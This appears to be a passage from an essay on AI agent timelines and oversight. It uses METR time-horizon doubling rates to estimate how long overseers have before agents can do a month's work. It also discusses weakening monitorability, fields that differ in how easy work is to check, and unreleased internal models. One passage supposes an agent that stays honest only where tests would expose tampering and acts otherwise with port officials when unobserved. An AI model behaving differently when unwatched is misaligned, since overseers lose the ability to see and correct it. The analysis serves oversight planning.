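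The history of language models only partly fits the argument. In 2023 AutoGPT could draw on everything its language model had learned about planning, but it was still clumsy. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at under four minutes. Agents became good at long tasks only after developers trained them on such tasks, so knowledge about planning was not enough, and people had a few years to study weak agents. But a later agent that already had the skills for long tasks could make much better use of that knowledge.

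The conclusion that agents should be sped up is weaker still. Speeding them up would also make their harms arrive sooner and leave less time to learn how to oversee them. Overseers can use planning tools too, for instance to look for flaws in an agent's proposals, as Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to do. And now that millions of people have set up agents, there is little left to gain from making the first ones arrive sooner. Slowing the growth of planning ability may still be worthwhile, but that doesn't require speeding up agents.

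### From two days' work to a month's

METR's time horizons, which describe the tasks agents can do by how long people take over them, allow a rough estimate of how much time overseers have. Suppose they want to prepare for agents that can do a month's work, about 167 hours, and start when agents can do 16 hours' work. The time available is

doubling time × log₂(167/16) = doubling time × 3.38.

This is roughly 440 days with the doubling time of 131 days that METR measured from 2023, and roughly 665 days with the 196 days it measured from 2019. Defining a month as four 40-hour weeks, as the newsletter Understanding AI does, shortens these periods by only about two per cent. The uncertainty in the trend matters more, since METR's 95 per cent range for the faster doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a period of about 360 to 545 days.

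A government that needs 18 months to write and enforce a rule on monitoring agents would be ready in time on the slower trend but more than three months late on the faster one. This difference is useful to know because people have to decide when to start preparing, well before they can tell which trend is right.

The start of the period is much harder to date. Cotra reports that METR's 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more doublings than the period itself, from 16 hours to 167. From that measurement alone, overseers could not have known whether the period had yet to begin or was more than half over. By November 2026, the best public models could do about a week's work, or 40 hours. If that doubles every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal gives, about seven months remain before agents can do a month's work. The 131-day trend leaves nine months and the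 196-day trend 13.

People could lose oversight before or after any of these dates. A month-long project may be easy to supervise if the agent stops every evening for a person to review its work, while a million two-hour jobs may be impossible to check. The figures also don't show what an agent will aim at. Overseers would need a second forecast, of how quickly people are losing the ability to see and correct what agents do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from tests of unreleased models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected, but this finding doesn't show when oversight would be lost.

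### A different order for each job

A more basic objection is that all three moments are really gradual changes, which arrive at different times for different kinds of work. In March 2026, when METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents could already do more than 100 hours' work on software tasks with extremely precise instructions. Eight months later, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. So agents could not yet replace an employee by Epoch AI's standard, even though on Cotra's estimate they were already past the 16-hour mark in March for precisely specified software tasks.

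Oversight varies just as much between fields, because software is much quicker to check than research. Agents became skilled at software while people could still check most of what they did, but people might lose the ability to judge a research agent's plans before it has had a chance to carry out any of them.

This is a good reason not to look for a single date on which AI systems become agents or people lose control of them. But the order still matters for each kind of work, because people need to see an agent's mistakes while they can correct them. Gradual change gives some warning, but the warning may not carry over from one job to another. If the freight system writes software honestly because tests would expose any tampering, the company learns little about how the system will deal with port officials when nobody checks their conversations.

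Outsiders may not get the warning at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they did, the onset of a new behaviour might be visible only inside a company. METR's November figures come from Kinniment and colleagues' tests of public models. If a company's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones, outsiders who thought they had 440 days to prepare would have about 260.

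AISI wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. To catch them, overseers would need to test models during training and while staff use them inside the company. A rule that requires tests only before release would not apply to a model that its developer never releases.
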